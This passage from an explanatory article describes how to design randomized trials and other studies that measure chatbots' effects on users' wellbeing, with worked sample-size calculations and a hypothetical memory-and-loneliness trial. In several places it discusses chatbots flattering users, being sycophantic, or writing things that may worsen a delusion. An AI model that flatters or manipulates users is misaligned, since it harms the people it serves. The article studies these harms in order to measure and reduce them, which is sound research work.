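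An outcome matters in itself if people would care about it whether or not anyone measured it, as they would about recovering from an illness. A proxy is enough only if earlier research has shown that it tracks such an outcome. The length of the study matters because a chatbot's novelty may wear off within a week, while a skill may take months to decline.

An average can hide harm to some users, a problem Mondal and Bhardwaj call "distributional concealment". In their invented example, a company considers giving a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The assistant's benchmark scores are excellent, but its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior ones. If 80% of the engineers were senior and the rest junior, the average would be +0.26, and the company might not notice that its junior engineers were worse off.

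If developers know the cause, they know what to change. Knowing the cause also helps others judge whether a finding will apply to later versions of the model. If flattery caused a harm, a new model that flatters as much will probably cause it too.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a check on overclaiming. Researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that gives the people studied, the AI they could use, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and the period. "Chatbots make people lonelier" fails because it leaves out the comparison, the size of the effect, and the period. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

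### Staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues break the gap between evaluation and deployment down into assumptions that fail in practice. They propose testing medical models in stages, starting with a benchmark, because using a trial to find a chatbot's basic factual errors is expensive.

They would have the designers of each benchmark publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form stating what the benchmark takes for granted. Anyone thinking of deploying a model would then note whether each assumption holds in their own setting. This is a shortened version of the card they filled in for the medical cases in Bean and colleagues' trial:

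| Question | Answer for the benchmark | Does it hold when patients use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own messages |
| Are the examples complete? | Yes | Partially, as patients may omit or misreport things |
| Is there one message or several? | One | No, patients and the model go back and forth |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
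| What does the benchmark measure? | How often the model is right | No, the outcome depends on what the patient does |

The evaluation has five steps:

1. Run a benchmark and use its card to find where it differs from the intended use.
2. Collect real conversations to test the assumptions about what users write.
3. Measure how much performance falls under those conditions, and improve the model until the loss is acceptable.
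4. Rank the assumptions about what happens after the conversation, and look for existing evidence on each.
5. Run behavioural studies or trials on the important assumptions that lack evidence.

Suppose a health service wants to offer a chatbot to people with asthma. It could collect patients' messages and test whether the chatbot still recognises an emergency. Those messages would not show whether a patient who reads "go to hospital" goes, so the service would need to study that separately. If nearly everyone went, the quality of the advice would be a reasonable guide to patients' decisions. If many stayed at home, the service could measure decisions directly or change the product, such as by adding a reminder.

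Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that this costs too much by arguing that a few samples are enough to test the assumptions about conversations. That is true for large failures, but 50 conversations could easily miss a small difference and would almost certainly miss a rare one. Their claim that practitioners can safely deploy a model once the remaining loss is low enough goes too far, because the procedure mainly checks average performance and could miss a harm that is rare or slow to appear. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated BenchmarkCards.

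Mondal and Bhardwaj also respond to the objection that a company could simply release the system and monitor it. They say monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it. In a hospital, it may also not show whether the harm came from the model, the way clinicians used it, or local routines. They want companies to register a plan before deployment, stating the outcomes, the expected causes and the comparison, and then monitor the system using that plan.

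### How many people a trial needs

Researchers commonly choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect they care about, with a test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no effect. Suppose they compare two groups of n people each, and measure the effect d in standard deviations. By chance alone, the difference between the two averages varies with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). The true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as that (1.96 for the 5% test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), so:

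n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

An effect of 0.1, about what the two-week deactivation experiment found for loneliness, therefore requires around 1,570 people in each group.

A baseline measurement can greatly reduce this number. How lonely people are before a study predicts much of how lonely they are afterwards, and researchers can remove the predictable part. If the correlation between the two measurements is r, the share of variation left is 1 − r². For r = 0.8 this is 0.36, which reduces 1,570 to about 565. Researchers should take the baseline measurement before people learn which group they are in, since knowing could affect their answers.

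| Aim | Correlation with baseline | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.3 | No baseline | 175 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 | No baseline | 1,570 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,180 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 | 0.8 | 565 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% | 0.8 | 960 |
| Detect a difference of 0.1 between the effects on two equal subgroups | 0.8 | 2,260 |

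*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter false-alarm rate for new claims about AI. The last row uses its rule that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many people.

The same guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate exists. They call this conservative, but it is optimistic for wellbeing. A trial with 175 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.1 only about 15% of the time. If only half of the people with access to a feature use it, the average effect halves and the required sample quadruples.

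### Harms too rare for a trial

Sharma and colleagues estimate that severe potential for reality distortion occurs in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. If a new feature doubled that rate, a trial would need about 30,600 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every conversation came from a different person.

A group of 565 people having 40 conversations each would produce 22,600 conversations, about 17 of them severe at the original rate. But if one deluded person accounted for ten of the 17, the result would depend mostly on which group that person was in. The trial would need many more people, not just more conversations.

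Company records can supply enough conversations to include rare cases. At the same rate, the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined would include about 1,140 severe ones. But automatic classifiers make mistakes, and for rare events most of the flagged cases can be false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem with testing for a rare disease.

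Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time for both severe and ordinary conversations. If 1,000 of 1.3 million conversations were severe, it would flag 990 of them, along with 12,990 ordinary ones. Only 7% of the flagged conversations would be severe, so people would need to check a sample by hand.

Researchers need case studies to show that someone came to harm, because even a correct flag doesn't establish that. With a person's consent, they could interview the person and their family, read months of conversations, and compare the dates with medical records. This could show whether a delusion began before the person used the chatbot, and what the chatbot wrote before the delusion got worse. Researchers also need the larger set of conversation records, because case studies cannot show how common such harm is.

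A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. Suppose 1,300 people have ten conversations each in a month, and ten of the 13,000 conversations are severe. If ten people had one severe conversation each, the problem affected 1 in 130 people. If one person had all ten, it affected 1 in 1,300.

OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT from October 2025 give both users and messages:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
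|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Someone who saw only the message column would greatly underestimate how many people are involved. The two suicide figures are not quite comparable, because the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected in a year, since different people may be in crisis each week.

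### When the model changes before the study ends

By the time a trial is published, the model it tested may no longer be available. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). In 62% of the trials, the developer had stopped releasing new versions of the model family.

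They argue that this is due more to researchers' choice of model than to the length of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. The argument is weak because it relies on only 22 trials, and because a team that chose GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to publish would also count as having studied a discontinued model.

An old study isn't necessarily obsolete, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to describe current products. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which audited 40 publications, points out that a study can remain authoritative about a past system after 500 days, while a benchmark result can mislead after 20 if it is presented as a claim about "AI" in general.

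Researchers can keep the same model version throughout a trial, but then they can't fix its faults during that time. If they allow updates, they may no longer know which version they tested. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) let participants use Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through data collection. It found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants had used the new model.

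Researchers could recruit a standing panel of several thousand people, take baseline measurements and survey them for years. They could then start studying a new model within days of its release, and they could also detect slow changes. Without random assignment, though, a rise in loneliness after a release might be due to winter or to the news. The people who stay in a panel for years may also be unusual.

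A company can turn a staggered release into an experiment by choosing at random who gets a new feature first. This is cheap, and everyone eventually gets the feature. The experiment doesn't work if paying customers or volunteers go first, because they may differ from other users. The comparison ends when the last users get the feature, which may be after only a few weeks.

To study effects that take months to appear, a company could keep a holdout group: a small random share of users who go without the feature for longer. One per cent of 100 million users would be a million people, enough to study fairly rare harms. But the company would have to maintain the old version, and some people in the group might switch to a competitor that offers the feature.

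Outside researchers can't arrange staggered releases or holdouts on their own, but they can study properties that persist across models. *Trials of Intervention Principles*, a 2015 paper on digital health, proposed testing the principle behind a product while allowing the technology to improve. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to schools. A tutor's model and interface may change quickly. Its functions, such as diagnosing a pupil's errors, may change more slowly, and its teaching purpose more slowly still. But the same property may have a different effect in a more capable model, so researchers would still need to repeat some trials.

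Staggered releases probably provide the most evidence for the effort at companies that already introduce features gradually. Holdouts are worth the extra work when the possible harm would develop slowly, and panels can help researchers decide which changes to test in a trial.

Two other designs are faster but suit fewer questions. One is the micro-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign the same person to different versions many times. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) did this with 25 psychology students over five weeks, randomly choosing how they reviewed each practice session and measuring, among other things, the skills they used in the next one. This design works for effects that appear and fade quickly, but would not suit loneliness, because last week's version could still be affecting someone this week.

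*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes reusing a patient's results from an earlier trial when the old and new models agree about that patient. In three case studies, successive versions agreed 46–65% of the time. The method suits models that output a prediction, such as high or low risk, but is less suited to chatbots because they rarely produce the same conversation twice.

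Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, would change the standard of evidence as well as the studies. According to the University of Cambridge's description of the proposal, society would need less evidence to start testing remedies if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. This would give companies a reason to cooperate. A lower standard would produce more false alarms, but they should do only modest harm if the response is to test a remedy rather than ban the product.

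### Limits on withholding or degrading a system

Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better. Researchers with good reason to think a version is dangerous should not give it to people just to measure the danger. They can often test an improvement instead. For example, if a chatbot already flatters its users, a company could make it franker for a random half of them and leave it unchanged for the rest.

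Delaying a new feature usually does people little harm, but removing one they rely on can distress them. Safety features such as crisis-line details should stay on in every group unless researchers have strong safeguards, such as clinical supervision. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for measuring harms in the same way in every group, setting rules in advance for pausing a study, and treating a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm.

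People should know that they are in a study and that researchers will read or analyse their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend renewing consent during a long study, because people may discuss things they didn't expect to when they signed up. A company hardly needs permission to test the colour of a button, but it should ask users before testing whether a change makes them lonelier, because that is research on their health.

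### Testing a claim about memory

Suppose a company announces that "this assistant's new memory feature reduces loneliness". The claim doesn't specify a comparison, and two are important. Users could be less lonely than they would be with the same assistant without memory, yet lonelier than they would be with no assistant.

The study therefore needs three groups: one that uses the assistant with memory, one that uses it without memory, and one that does a daily activity that doesn't involve AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, with a similar non-AI group, and measured loneliness before participants knew which task they would do. For the memory study, researchers could recruit adults who have never used the assistant, so that nobody loses something they depend on.

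Before recruiting anyone, the team uses probes on the model's internals to measure warmth and sycophancy. They give the model the same messages with a real summary of a user's past conversations, an irrelevant summary of the same length, or no summary. If only the real summary makes the model more sycophantic, memory may affect users partly through flattery, and the team can try to correct this first.

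Next they test the finished app with simulated users over several invented weeks. They check whether it recalls facts correctly and whether it encourages users to see their friends or to keep chatting. They then run a two-week pilot with 100 volunteers to find out how real conversations differ from simulated ones and how many people use the memory.

If an effect averages 0.1 among 80% of a group and is zero among the rest, it averages 0.08 across the whole group. Detecting it requires 15.7 / 0.08², or about 2,450 people per group. Adjusting for a baseline measure that correlates 0.8 with the outcome reduces this to about 880. If 15% drop out, the team needs to recruit about 1,040 people per group, or 3,120 across three groups.

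The trial lasts twelve weeks. The team registers loneliness, measured with a validated questionnaire, as its main outcome, and also records how often people meet friends or family. It keeps the model fixed unless an urgent safety update is necessary, in which case both assistant groups get the update on the same day.

*LLM Novice Uplift* notes that no placebo exists for a language model, but the absence of a single feature is easier to disguise. In a study of memory, the control group could use an assistant that remembers only trivial preferences, such as preferred reply length. If both groups think their assistant remembers them, a difference between the groups is less likely to come from expectations.

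The team also plans to compare people who were lonely at the start with those who weren't. With this sample, the study could reliably detect a difference in effect between the two groups only if that difference were about twice as large as the main effect, so a null result would be weak evidence about the loneliest users.

The trial is also too small to rule out rare harms. If participants consent, software screens their conversations and clinicians read the ones it flags. When the company releases the feature more widely, it randomizes who gets it first, compares the number of severe cases per person between early and late users, and invites some of the people affected to take part in case studies.

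The team measures loneliness again six months after the trial. Offering memory to the comparison groups as soon as the trial ends would seem fairer, but it would leave the follow-up without a comparison. A reasonable compromise is to tell people at the start that they will get it after the follow-up, unless a clear benefit or harm appears sooner.

Suppose at twelve weeks the memory group is 0.08 standard deviations less lonely than the group without memory, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.14, and no different from the group with the non-AI activity. The company could then say that this version's memory feature made new adult users slightly less lonely over twelve weeks, compared with the same assistant without it, but not that the assistant itself reduces loneliness.

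When the company replaces the model, the team repeats the internal check and the tests of the app. If the results look the same as before, a staggered release with a short loneliness survey may be enough. If the new model uses the memory to flatter people more than the old one did, the team should run the trial again.
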